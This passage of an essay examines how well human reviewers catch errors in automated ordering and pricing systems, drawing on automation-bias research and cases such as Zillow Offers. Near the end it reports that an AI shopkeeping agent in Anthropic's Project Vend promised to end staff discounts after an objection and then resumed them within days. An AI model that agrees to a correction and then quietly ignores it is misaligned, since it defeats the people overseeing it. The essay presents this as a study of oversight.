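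Forecasts also move for ordinary reasons, and the extra 8% will push some of them over the limit. If a 20% limit normally flags 1% of sound forecasts and the movements follow a bell curve, the faulty feed would produce about 1,800 alerts from those products instead of 300. Each would show a product up by a little over 20%, which a planner might reasonably approve. The queue would grow to almost 3,800, and planners would see only 38 of the scattered errors instead of 64, unless someone noticed that so many alerts came from the same place.

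### Checking totals

A group total can reveal a shared error because the ups and downs of individual products largely cancel out. In the example, one forecast typically moves by about 7.8% for ordinary reasons. Averaging over the 30,000 products leaves mainly the movements they share, such as the effect of the weather. If these shared movements are typically 2%, an 8% jump stands out. The table assumes that all 200,000 forecasts are of similar size.

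| What someone checks | Ordinary movement | Movement caused by the fault | Fault compared with ordinary movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One product | 7.8% | 8% | 1.0 times |
| The 30,000 products that use the feed | 2% | 8% | 4.0 times |
| All 200,000 products | 2% | 1.2% | 0.6 times |

The fault is even harder to see in the company-wide total than in a single product, because the 170,000 unaffected products dilute it. A company needs totals for groups of products that could fail together, such as all those that use the same feed, supplier file or currency table.

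*Outlier detection in network revenue management* (2021) applies a similar idea to railways. It groups sections of the network with similar booking patterns, looks for unusual demand within each group and gives analysts a ranked list of alerts. This worked better than analysing each section separately.

Each month, Microsoft checks how its demand plan for computer hardware has changed, including the total number of servers. According to *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (2025), this used to take planners several days and often involved engineers and data scientists from other teams. A language model now writes a report that explains the changes and flags possible errors for planners to review. A monthly check suits servers, but a grocer that checked monthly could place weeks of bad orders before anyone reviewed them.

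### Checking the data before the forecast

Checks on input data can stop a shared error before it reaches any order. A sales file loaded three times produces three times the usual number of rows, so a simple count would expose the error. *Auto-Validate* (Song, 2021) notes that data feeds often change unexpectedly and break the systems that depend on them without visible failure.

A planner who reviews one product at a time may correct a bad forecast without fixing its cause. *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, published by TheWrap, describes how Amazon moved in 2015 from showing staff its forecasts to a programme called Hands off the Wheel. Its forecasting team, led by Herbrich, covered 20 million products. When the software forecast demand for white socks poorly, Herbrich ordered a review of its inputs. According to the article, the review found 58,000 colour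 categories, many created by misspellings, and standardising the colours solved the problem. A planner could have corrected the sock forecast by hand, but any other products with misspelt colours would have kept their bad forecasts.

Input checks can also produce too many alarms, as Meta's did. Shankar and colleagues replaced them with a method that groups related inputs and raises an alarm when a whole group behaves abnormally. It compares each day with many earlier days, so that an ordinary weekend doesn't look like a fault. In tests on two Instagram datasets, each covering about a month, its alerts were on average 2.1 times as precise as those of an earlier method. In one incident, engineers had spent several days looking for the cause of a drop in performance, and most of the model's more than 10,000 inputs looked abnormal in some way. The names of the inputs in the most abnormal group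 pointed to an audio bug.

Once a check has found a faulty feed, someone has to decide what to do with the orders that depend on it. Kazemzadeh and Naderi would hold the affected forecasts or use an approved fallback, and require any total to disclose what is missing. In the 8% example, if the company held all 30,000 orders and never replaced them, it would lose more than $16 million to avoid a loss of $110,000. It would do much better to use the previous day's forecasts until the feed was repaired.

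### Watching for drift

Drift is a lasting change in the data or in a system's accuracy. It can be too small to notice on any one day, so a company has to add up errors over time. Suppose forecasts for a group of products run 3% too high every week, and random errors typically add or subtract 2%. One week at 3% is unremarkable. After n weeks, the accumulated error is 3n, while random errors alone would typically add up to only 2√n, provided they are independent. The ratio is

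3n / (2√n) = 1.5√n,

which reaches 3 after four weeks. At that point chance is an unlikely explanation.

This method results in slightly excessive orders for four weeks. It also can't distinguish a data fault from a real change, such as a new competitor taking 3% of sales, so somebody still has to find out which it is.

Finding the cause also matters for later forecasts. *Identifying and Responding to Outlier Demand in Revenue Management* (2019) points out that unusual demand can contaminate the data used for future forecasts as well as the current one. Suppose a planner cancels the order for 313.5 units but leaves the tripled sales in the records. Next year's forecast of 300 will then match the same season a year earlier, so a rule that compares the two will not trigger an alert, and the order will go out.

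## Whether reviewers recognise the errors they are shown

If an exception rule puts the order for 313.5 units into a planner's queue, she still has to notice that the order is wrong. The 70% recognition rate in the example of ten planners was an assumption. The real share of errors that planners recognise when they read them depends on how rare errors are, how well the software has performed before, how much practice the planners get and what happens to them when they object.

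Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on software security, describes two kinds of resulting mistake. In an error of commission, a person follows incorrect advice, as when the planner approves 313.5. In an error of omission, she misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the bias seems to vary in strength with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. This variation matters here because most of the experiments come from aviation, recruitment and online data work, and very few involve ordering stock.

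### Rare errors

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the same problem in industrial plants, where operators watch an automated process and take over when it goes wrong. Drawing on vigilance experiments from around 1950, Bainbridge argued that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm therefore has to monitor the process, and somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking in what they are. A planner could likewise click "approve" on 60 orders without taking in what they contain.

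*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises later human studies, which agree that people detect fewer signals as the signals become rarer and the watch gets longer. The paper itself tests language models, so it adds little evidence of its own about people.

A review queue is less monotonous than a control panel, since every alert asks for a decision. Rarity can still do harm by changing how much a suspicion is worth. Suppose 80% of wrong orders strike the planner as odd, and so do 10% of sound ones. In the earlier queue, where 11% of the alerts were real errors, an odd-looking order is wrong about half the time. If she reviewed every order and only 1% were wrong, the figure would be

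(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.10) ≈ 7.5%.

The reviewer is equally good at telling the two apart in both cases. But in the second case about 12 of every 13 suspicions are wrong, and she will probably learn to ignore them. That would be a mistake at the prices in the running example. Correcting the tripled order saves 376 dollars, so following up a suspicion with a 7.5% chance of being right saves about 28 dollars on average.

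### A long good record

Bainbridge also thought that operators would monitor a system poorly once it had worked acceptably for a long time. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested a similar idea. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions. For some people the routine's reliability stayed high or stayed low, and for others it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those whose routine varied.

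The constant group included people whose routine was consistently bad, so a steady record may matter as much as a good one. A planner could get used to a system that is often wrong in familiar ways and miss a new kind of error.

When monitoring was their only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. No session exceeded Bainbridge's half-hour limit, so the result doesn't refute it. It does suggest that divided attention causes many of the misses, and planners also have to call suppliers and attend meetings. However, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, notes that researchers have also found automation bias in people with a single task, perhaps because the machine's output was hard to verify.

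Expertise may not protect reviewers much from automation bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed the experiments and concluded that the bias affects experts as well as novices, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it.

Automation bias appears weaker when experts do their own work. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected the bias and four that didn't. All four used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. Among the nine, the evidence of bias was much weaker in studies that also met this condition. Five of the nine used online workers, who had no stake in the outcome and wanted to finish quickly. These findings are encouraging for planners, though perhaps less so for those who have already reviewed dozens of alerts that day.

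In an experiment reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the general public followed incorrect AI advice in 143 cases (9.0%), while US military cadets at West Point did so in 20 (3.9%). The difference is far too large to be due to chance. But cadets differ from the public in so many ways that the result can't be credited to their training, and the experiment didn't examine errors of omission.

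### Recruiters with better and worse software

The best-known test of whether better software makes professionals careless comes from hiring. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua paid 181 recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software engineering job and decide whether each applicant's mathematical ability was high enough for an interview. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew every applicant's real score.

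Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work with no AI or with one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or almost always. He told those with an AI how accurate it was. Recruiters practised on 12 applications with feedback, and the remaining 32 counted towards the results. They earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to 20 dollars for accuracy. He excluded 19 people who failed an attention check. For each AI, the table shows the average for recruiters working alone plus the AI's estimated effect.

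| Help the recruiter had | Recommendations followed | Recruiter's accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| AI right 75% of the time | 53% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| AI right 85% of the time | 74% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| AI almost always right | 85% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI did slightly better than those with the 85% AI. On the yes-or-no decisions, the gap was one point and could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.5). On a ten-point scale that also counted the recruiters' confidence, the gap was about 0.2 points and just short of statistical significance (p between 0.05 and 0.06). The evidence for the popular version of the finding, that better AI makes people perform worse, is therefore weak.

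The difference in effort is much clearer, but it comes from the recruiters with the worse AI, who spent ten seconds longer on each application. Those with the 85% AI spent about as long as those with no AI. The experiment is better evidence that people work harder when they know their software is unreliable than that good software makes them less attentive.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, objects that the 85% accurate AI working alone would have beaten the recruiters who used it by more than ten points, so a company interested only in average accuracy should have used the AI without them. He also doubts that the result would replicate. Dell'Acqua described one AI as performing "very well" and the other as performing "well", so the wording might have mattered more than the percentages.

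Average accuracy isn't quite what a veto needs, though. It needs people to overturn the machine's mistakes, and the published averages allow a rough estimate of how often they did. A recruiter is right when she follows a correct recommendation or overturns a wrong one, which means that

mistakes overturned = (her accuracy − share followed + AI's error rate) / 2.

For the 85% AI, this gives (0.744 − 0.739 + 0.15) / 2, or about 8 of the 15 mistakes in every 100 recommendations. The recruiters would also have overturned about 18 of the 85 correct ones. For the 75% AI, the same calculation gives almost 24 of 25 mistakes and 23 of 75 correct recommendations. The figure of 24 out of 25 is too high to take literally, because these recruiters were right only 72% of the time on their own and small inaccuracies in the averages change the result a lot. It is still believable that people who distrust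 their software catch more of its mistakes and also overturn more of its correct recommendations.

It is unclear how far this applies to planners. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study worked for about an hour with an AI whose accuracy they knew, while a planner may use one system for years and have to guess how accurate it is.

### Skills that nobody practises

In the plants Bainbridge described, an experienced operator could bring a process to a new level smoothly, while a beginner overshot and had to correct. She argued that someone who only monitors gradually becomes a beginner again, yet has to take over when something unusual happens. Knowledge also fades, because people remember best what they use often. The first monitors relied on skills they had gained by running the process by hand, and their successors would lack those skills.

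Operators also needed to know what was going on at the time, so some came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A planner who writes her own orders knows that last week's promotion has ended and that the supplier is running late. After two years of approving the software's orders, she may know mainly what the software usually proposes. If a lasting data error has inflated its forecasts, 300 will look normal to her.

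Reviewers also face a difficulty that practice can't cure. A company installs the software because it makes these decisions better than people do, and then asks a person to check its decisions. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. The person can judge only whether a decision looks acceptable. That should be enough to question a forecast of 300 when sales have always been 100, but not to tell whether a forecast of 108 is wrong.

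Recent evidence on how fast planners forget what normal demand looks like is indirect. *Trusting the Tool* cites a study in which people with fluent AI assistance felt they understood a lot but learned the least. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, cite another in which AI improved people's immediate work but left them more bored and less motivated when they went back to working alone.

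### When approving is the easier choice

A planner can think that 300 looks odd and approve it anyway. Checking takes eight minutes, which costs the shop 5 dollars if her time is worth 37.50 dollars an hour. If a check always settles the matter and a correction saves 376 dollars, checking pays whenever the chance of an error is above

5 / 376 = 1.3%.

In a queue where 11% of alerts are real errors, each check is worth about 40 dollars to the shop, so the reviewer should check them all. But she doesn't lose the 376 dollars herself. Suppose she feels only a tenth of that loss, through her bonus or her boss's displeasure, while the eight minutes for each check come entirely out of her own day. Checking is then worth her time only if more than 13% of alerts are real errors, so she has good reason to approve the whole queue. Blame can give her even more reason to approve, because she can point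 to the software if she approves a bad order but will be held responsible for the empty shelf if she blocks a good one.

Extra work further discourages people from objecting, as it presumably did for the property managers who had to explain each rejection to RealPage. Beck and colleagues tested this on 2,784 online workers in the United States, who each checked ten greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Workers who were required to correct the errors they flagged made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect.

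A person's attitude to AI, which the researchers surveyed a week before the task, was the strongest predictor of performance. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall. Scepticism can't be assigned at random, so sceptics may have done better because they were also more careful. The finding about extra work probably applies to planners better than the one about bonuses, because a planner, whose pay and career can depend on her decisions, has more at stake than someone reviewing ten items online.

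### Why a company might prefer less reliable software

If people try less hard as software improves, a company could in theory gain by deliberately using worse software. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, worked out when this would be true.

In their model, the software finds the best option for the company with probability E. An employee finds her own preferred option with probability e, which she can raise by working harder. Her preference isn't quite the company's, so it brings the company only a fraction α of the best option's value. Whoever has authority chooses if they have found something, and otherwise accepts the other's suggestion. If the best option is worth 1, the company gets on average

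E + (1 − E) × e × α when the software decides,

e × α + (1 − e) × E when the employee decides.

The employee works less when the software has authority, because her effort matters only if the software finds nothing. In a simple version of the model, her effort is 1 − E when the software decides and 1 − βE when she does. Here β is how much the company's favourite option is worth to her compared with her own. When β is low, she works harder to avoid the software's choice because she would dislike it. In the table, α is 0.95 and β is 0.5.

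| How often the software finds the best option | Her effort if the software decides | Company's result | Her effort if she decides | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Always | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

With these numbers, the company should leave the decision to the employee until the software is right about 94% of the time. Software that is right half the time is worse than none, because the company loses more from the employee's reduced effort than it gains from the software's answers. The simple version exaggerates this loss by assuming that an employee working alone always finds a good option. If her effort responds only weakly to the software's quality, or if her aims differ a lot from the company's, improving the software helps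 the company.

Athey and colleagues describe two ways a company might deliberately keep people attentive. If it lets the software decide, it might make the software less reliable than it could be. If it lets the employee decide, it might choose software biased towards options she particularly dislikes. Neither looks attractive for stock orders. Worse forecasts would cost the shop money on every ordinary product and might not make staff more attentive. Bainbridge had already warned that deliberately raising a computer's failure rate would destroy the operator's trust in it.

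The model is also less useful for gross errors than it first appears. In its basic form, it assumes that software offers no answer when it can't find one, so the employee knows she has to look for it herself. But when a sales file is loaded three times, the software still produces an answer that looks as reliable as any other. Giving the planner authority may make her try harder in general, but she gets no signal that this particular order needs more effort.

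### What a blocked order never reveals

*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (2023), a theoretical paper by de Véricourt and Gurkan, explains why a planner may never learn from experience how far to trust her software. In the paper's model, a supervisor learns whether the machine was right only when she acts. For example, a doctor who decides against a biopsy doesn't learn what it would have found.

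In retail, blocking a new product has the same effect. Say the software recommends 100 new products, of which 60 would sell well. The planner stocks 50 of them and 35 succeed, so she sees a success rate of 70% and believes her selection works. Of the 50 she refused, 25 would also have sold well. The shop has no sales data for those products, so she can't tell that half of her vetoes blocked a good one.

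Changing an ordinary order hides less information about demand. If a reviewer cuts an order from 313.5 units to 113.5 and customers buy 100, she knows that the forecast was wrong. But if the shop sells out, she can't tell whether customers wanted 115 or 300.

De Véricourt and Gurkan show that a planner can stay unsure forever whether her software is good or poor, even if she reasons correctly about every result she sees. Suppose good software recommends 80% of the products that would succeed and 20% of the duds, while poor software recommends 60% and 40%. While she follows its advice, each success should raise her odds that the software is good by a third (0.8 / 0.6), and each dud should halve them (0.2 / 0.4).

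Now suppose the software is good, but only 10 new products in every 100 are worth stocking. It recommends 8 of those 10 and 18 of the 90 duds. The reviewer sees 8 successes and 18 failures, and stops trusting it. She doesn't find out that it was right to reject the other 72 duds, because the shop never stocked them.

So she goes back to her own judgement. She now stocks some products that the software recommended and some that it didn't, which makes the comparison fairer, and her trust recovers. Then she starts following the software again, and the cycle repeats. At these rates, the cycle never ends if fewer than about 38% of new products are worth stocking.

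When more than about 62% of products are good, successes are so common that a planner with poor software may settle permanently on the belief that it is good. This is a mathematical result, and real planners may notice clues that the model omits, such as a competitor's full shelves. But it suggests that long experience of vetoing products isn't, by itself, good evidence that a planner knows when to veto.

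### Do explanations help?

Software can also give reasons for its recommendations. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research in which explanations sometimes made people rely on AI too much, but reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easier than doing the task alone. By that standard, "last week's sales were three times the usual level" is a useful explanation because the planner can check it in the sales file. "Seasonal interest is building" sounds just as reasonable, but she has no specific figure to check.

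The supermarket ordering agent in *Flowr* attaches written reasons to the products it flags. One sample entry reports demand 52% above the four-week average and attributes the increase to a promotion. This explanation saves the planner time if a promotion is running, but if someone has also loaded the sales file twice that week, she may attribute the whole increase to the promotion and miss the error.

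A planner who accepts more orders is not necessarily judging them better. Suppose 10 of 100 orders are wrong, and a planner without explanations rejects 6 of those and 14 good ones. With explanations, she rejects only 10 orders, so her acceptance rate rises from 80% to 90%. If she rejects the same 6 wrong orders and only 4 good ones, the explanations have helped her a great deal. If she rejects 2 wrong orders and 8 good ones, the explanations have led her to miss four more errors.

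Zara's trial of a reference point for expected revenue measured acceptance. Balakrishnan and colleagues told people which inputs an algorithm used and measured prediction error, which is more informative than acceptance. But their participants were making ordinary demand predictions, so the study doesn't show whether they would have spotted a corrupted input.

### People who beat the software

The recent test closest to a planner's job is more favourable to human review. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* reports a classroom experiment in which 69 participants managed stock in a computer game based on real demand data. Each played three rounds, one for each arrangement in the table below that involves a person. The score reflects profit, and higher is better.

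| Who decides | Score |
|---|---|
| A standard ordering formula | 0.376 |
| A person, advised by the formula | 0.466 |
| A language model, advised by the formula | 0.482 |
| A person, advised by the language model and shown its reasoning | 0.534 |
| The language model, with a person giving guidance every four periods | 0.464 |

People who read the language model's advice and reasoning earned more than the model did alone, and more than people who saw only the formula's figure. The researchers estimate that at least 30% to 60% of participants, depending on the product, did better with the AI than they or the AI would have done alone. People improved on the model's advice when it was based on a mistake about the situation, for example when it did not account for an order that had been lost.

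The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of showing the reasoning, because participants who saw it also got better recommendations. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have had to show some people the same recommendations without the reasoning.

The result fits other evidence that people improve on the software's decisions when they know or notice something it doesn't account for, as the car-parts merchants did with new products. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, the benefit of the 75% AI came mainly from more experienced recruiters, who were readier to think for themselves. When the AI was almost always right, this independence made it less useful to them. It raised their accuracy by 11 percentage points, compared with 17 for less experienced recruiters.

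But the game left out most of what makes review difficult. Participants managed one product at a time, their software didn't have years of good results behind it, and lost orders were part of the challenge. A planner with 60 alerts to read has none of those advantages. People also contributed least in the arrangement closest to automatic mode. When the language model placed the orders and participants could only offer guidance every four periods, they scored 0.464, slightly below the 0.482 that the model scored on its own.

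## Failures: who noticed, and who could stop them

People sometimes recognise an error and still can't stop it. Investors who sued the property company Zillow say this happened to its pricing analysts in 2021. Their business unit brought in roughly 60% of Zillow's revenue that spring, and by November the company had decided to close it.

### The sum Zillow's analysts could not change

In 2018 Zillow, which runs property websites, launched Zillow Offers to buy houses for cash, renovate them and resell them. An algorithm and a team of analysts estimated what each house was worth, and the company needed to predict prices three to six months ahead. It wanted to grow quickly because it expected growth to lower its costs per house, and it aimed to buy 5,000 homes a month by 2024.

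It bought only 1,856 houses in the whole first quarter of 2021. Prices were climbing, the estimates had fallen behind, and the offers were too low to tempt many owners. The fullest account of what followed is the *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), in which shareholders draw on press reports and interviews with unnamed former employees. No trial has tested their allegations.

The shareholders allege that Zillow's managers started Project Ketchup, a plan to catch up with its rival Opendoor, and began adding amounts to offers automatically. One former analyst said that he entered the details of a house in a spreadsheet and the software calculated a price. From about March 2021, a further amount appeared on top of that price, labelled OCS, for Offer Calibration System. He could change other values in the spreadsheet but not this one. Weekly emails told him not to be "alarmed"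 if his figures changed.

The additions were around $10,000 at first. He recalled pricing one house at $800,000 and seeing $75,000 (9.4%) added. The largest addition he remembered was $100,000. A second former employee estimated that by July the additions had raised offers nationwide by an average of 7% to 8%.

The analyst told his manager that the additions were distorting the values, but she never followed up. Other analysts complained to the machine-learning team in a company chat channel, but the team insisted that the model was working and the amounts were correct. The second employee asked whether Zillow was worried about overpaying. His superior replied that someone else was making the decisions and that the company had an increased appetite for risk.

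On this account, the analyst saw the inflated offers and recognised them, but he could not stop any of them, so his veto was worthless. By contrast, even a property manager using RealPage's software could change a rent if she was willing to type a reason and argue with her boss.

The table sets Zillow's purchases beside the former analyst's recollection of how the additions spread.

| Quarter of 2021 | Homes bought | Share of offers with an addition (alleged) |
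|---|---|---|
| January to March | 1,856 | About 10% when the additions began |
| April to June | 3,805 | Rising |
| July to September | 9,680 | From almost half in summer to 90% in September |
| October to December | 8,594 | Additions continued until November |

Sellers are more likely to accept an offer that is too high, so a company that overpays for houses also buys more of them. By contrast, loading a sales file three times produces a single stock order that is too large. Overpaying by $30,000 per house would have cost the company $56 million on the 1,856 houses it bought in the first quarter and $290 million on the 9,680 it bought in the third.

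### Two explanations for the same loss

On 2 November 2021, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close Zillow Offers and cut about 25% of its workforce. It wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million, because it had bought homes in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected another $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth quarter. The chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices, which he said was far greater than the company had anticipated.

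Some outsiders found this believable. Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program* quotes Ali Wolf, chief economist at the housing research firm Zonda, as saying that COVID "broke our models" and that it was no surprise they had struggled.

Employees who spoke to Business Insider, which the complaint quotes at length, blamed overenthusiastic managers more than the algorithm or unpredictable prices. The second former employee also said that Zillow had raised its offers without changing the algorithm.

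The two explanations could both be true. The former analyst believed that the additions reflected where the machine-learning team expected prices to be in 60 to 90 days, though he couldn't give a specific basis for this. If he was right, the additions were themselves forecasts. Suppose a house is worth $400,000 today and Zillow adds 7.5%, paying $430,000. US house prices were rising by nearly 20% a year in the summer of 2021. At that pace, the house would be worth about $438,000 after six months, and Zillow would gain about $8,000 before costs. If growth slowed to 6% a year, the house would be worth only about $412,000, and Zillow would lose about $18,000 before costs. That loss would result from both the managers' decision to pay more and an inaccurate forecast.

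Zillow's bet may have started as a reasonable correction to offers that were too low. The company aimed to earn within two percentage points of zero on each home before interest, but earned 5.76% in the second quarter. In August it told shareholders that it expected to move closer to its target range, which meant accepting thinner profits. The second former employee put the first round of additions at about 4%. Subtracting that from 5.76% leaves about 1.8%, inside the range. Subtracting the 7% to 8% he estimated for July gives a loss of roughly 1% to 2%, leaving nothing to absorb a slowdown. This calculation is rough, but it suggests that a moderate addition could have been reasonable.

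The size of the write-down is consistent with both accounts. Zillow held about 9,700 houses at the end of September, so the $304 million write-down averaged about $31,000 per house. It was reportedly asking $2.8 billion for 7,000 of them, or $400,000 each. The loss per house was nearly 8% of that asking price, close to the average addition the second employee described. But houses bought at a fair price would also have needed a write-down if the market had risen less than Zillow expected.

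The former analyst's evidence also calls for caution because he was judging his own work with hindsight. Zillow sometimes asked him to review houses that had failed to sell within 60 or 90 days, and he always concluded that they would have sold at his own price. Some of the owners also might not have sold to Zillow if it had offered only his price.

### Why Zillow took months to stop

By May 2021, according to a third former employee, managers in his region were discussing the overpayments in meetings. Outsiders noticed about five months later. On 4 October, analysts at RBC Capital Markets pointed to price cuts on Zillow's houses in Phoenix. Zillow confirmed on 18 October that it would sign no new contracts for the rest of the year, citing a backlog of renovations. At the end of the month, KeyBanc Capital Markets reported that Zillow was listing 66% of its houses for less than it had paid.

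The company's totals looked their best during the summer, just as its offers, according to the shareholders, were becoming too high. Houses take months to renovate and sell, so the profit reported for the second quarter came largely from homes bought before most of the additions.

The executives could stop purchases, but only slowly, because Zillow still had to buy the houses already under contract. It expected most of its fourth-quarter losses, which made up about 45% of the combined total, to come from homes it would buy in that quarter. By contrast, a planner who cancels a purchase order before the supplier ships it avoids the whole loss.

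Zillow also had trouble selling the houses it owned. Michigan Public (2021) reported that it bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032. The shareholders allege that Zillow had cut contractors' pay so far that many refused the work. In one south-eastern market, a former employee counted about 700 houses waiting for renovation in June and about 1,000 in September. Zillow blamed shortages of labour and supplies. Employees' estimates of the cost of holding an empty house ranged from $100 to $300 a day. At the shareholders' average of $208, the 9,700 houses would have cost about $2 million a day.

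### What the courts decided

Shareholders sued in November 2021. They accused Zillow and its executives of misleading them, partly by crediting better pricing models for a rise in purchases that came from the additions. In August 2024 a district judge allowed the shareholders to sue as a group, and on 26 September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld his decision. The *Appendix* to Zillow's later petition to the Supreme Court reprints the main rulings.

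Zillow argued that the earlier fall in its share price couldn't have been a reaction to news of the manual additions, because it didn't reveal them until 9 and 17 November 2021, after the period the lawsuit covers. The appeals court replied that Zillow's announcements had still revealed new information about its trouble pricing homes, which related closely enough to its earlier statements about progress. The court was deciding whether the case could proceed as a class action, not whether the additions caused the losses.

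On 5 October 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal (*Zillow Group, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Jeremy Jaeger*, 2026). Zillow's lawyers had denied any fraud and described Zillow Offers as a new business whose risks the company had disclosed and which hadn't worked out (Wolfe, 2026, *US Supreme Court won’t hear Zillow’s bid to escape investor class action*).

A judge had set the trial for September 2027, according to Law360's timeline of the case, *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*, but it will probably never take place because Zillow has agreed to settle. On 28 October 2026 the company agreed to pay $212.5 million without admitting wrongdoing, and it expected insurance to cover about $48 million of that, according to Stempel (2026), in *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*. The shareholders' law firm, Hagens Berman (2026), said it would ask the court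 for preliminary approval, after which shareholders can object or leave the group. If the judge approves the settlement, no court will decide which explanation of the losses is right.

The payment compensates investors for what executives allegedly told them, so it shouldn't be added to the $304 million as a further cost of bad offers.

### Opendoor's trouble with its algorithm

Opendoor, the rival Zillow was chasing, stayed in business but faced a falling market a year later. Bloomberg reported that Opendoor lost money on 42% of the homes it resold in August 2022. Retirement funds that held its shares sued, alleging that the company had made false statements about its AI-powered pricing algorithm. A federal judge in Arizona gave final approval to a $39 million settlement, as Mealey's reported in *Investors, Online Home-Selling Company Reach $39M Settlement In Stock-Drop Suit* (2026).

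Opendoor's investors sued over what the company had said its software could do, while Zillow's alleged that managers had secretly overruled the software. Readers might conclude from the first case that people should intervene more, and from the second that they should intervene less. Neither case went to trial, and the settlement amounts are a poor guide to which pricing system was worse, since they depend on how far the shares fell, how much insurance there is and how each side rates its chances in court.

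### When everyone could see that the forecasts were wrong

Retail forecasts failed much more visibly at the start of the pandemic. The Census Bureau's first estimates for March 2020 showed sales rising by about a quarter in a month at US food and drink shops and halving at clothing shops. Software trained on earlier years predicted neither change. MIT Technology Review reported in May 2020 that a company supplying sauces and condiments to shops in India had needed help with its automated inventory system after bulk orders made its forecasts inaccurate.

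Recognising these errors took no skill, because customers could see the empty shelves. Planners could also stop the software from ordering, but they had no better number to use instead, since they had as little experience of pandemics as the software had data on them.

In the running example, suppose panic buying triples demand for toilet paper from 100 packs to 300. A planner who overrides the forecast and orders 313.5 is right that week. If she orders the same amount the week after, when households have full cupboards and want only 100, she loses the same $427 that the tripled sales file would have cost her. Rejecting a bad forecast was easy in 2020, but planners also had to judge what demand would be instead. Nobody can say what the forecasting errors cost, because the pandemic would have disrupted supplies and sales even with perfect forecasts.

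### An hour of one-penny prices

Independent sellers on Amazon's British site used a program called RepricerExpress to keep their prices competitive automatically. On the evening of Friday 12 December 2014, a fault in the program cut prices to as little as one penny. The fault lasted about an hour, and shoppers rushed to buy.

Many sellers learned of the fault only when the orders came in. They had the right to set their own prices, but it was of little use when they weren't watching them. A seller who checked her prices every six hours would have had a one-in-six chance of checking during the one-hour fault, and some orders would already have gone through by then.

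Amazon said it cancelled most of the orders. It could do so because most of the items hadn't been dispatched yet. But Amazon's warehouses had already sent out some of the goods they held for sellers. The owner of one toy and costume business told The Guardian that she had lost about £20,000. The company behind the program apologised.

So Amazon, which hadn't made the error, had the best chance of stopping it. A shop that sends its orders straight to a supplier's warehouse has no second chance to stop an error unless the supplier questions an unusual order.

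### An agent that agreed with its critics

Early in 2025, the AI company Anthropic let an agent run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. It called the experiment Project Vend and ran it with Andon Labs, the company that later opened the Stockholm café. The agent used Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model that is now outdated. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over a chat service, while Andon Labs staff did the physical work.

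The agent ran the shop badly. When someone offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. An employee asked for a tungsten cube, and the agent then bought a batch of metal cubes and sold them at a loss. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to below $800.

The discounts are the most useful part of the story for the question of vetoes. The agent offered Anthropic's employees 25% off, although they made up about 99% of its customers. When an employee pointed this out, the agent agreed, announced that it would stop giving discounts, and went back to giving them within days. The employee had noticed the mistake, explained it correctly and apparently won the argument. But nothing outside the agent enforced the decision, so her objection was closer to advice than to a veto. (At Zillow, staff had the opposite problem, since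 the people they complained to didn't agree with them.)

Anthropic gave the agent a newer model and an AI manager for a second phase, which it described in December 2025. An employee asked the shop to fix a price in advance for a large quantity of onions, to be bought in January. Both agents favored the deal until another employee mentioned that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. The AI manager didn't help because it was no more likely to think of the law than the agent it supervised.

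| Case | Source of the error | Who noticed early | Could they stop it? | How long it ran | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zillow Offers (alleged) | Sums added to offers, probably based on uncertain forecasts | Pricing analysts | No | About eight months | $304 million write-down, with $240–265 million more expected |
| Retail forecasts, 2020 | Demand unlike anything in the data | Almost everyone | Yes, but without a better forecast | Weeks to months | Impossible to separate from the pandemic |
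| RepricerExpress | Software fault | Shoppers | They had no reason to, and sellers were often too late | About an hour | About £20,000 for one seller |
| Project Vend, first phase | The agent's own judgement | Employees who shopped there | They could object, but the agent relapsed | About a month | More than $200 |

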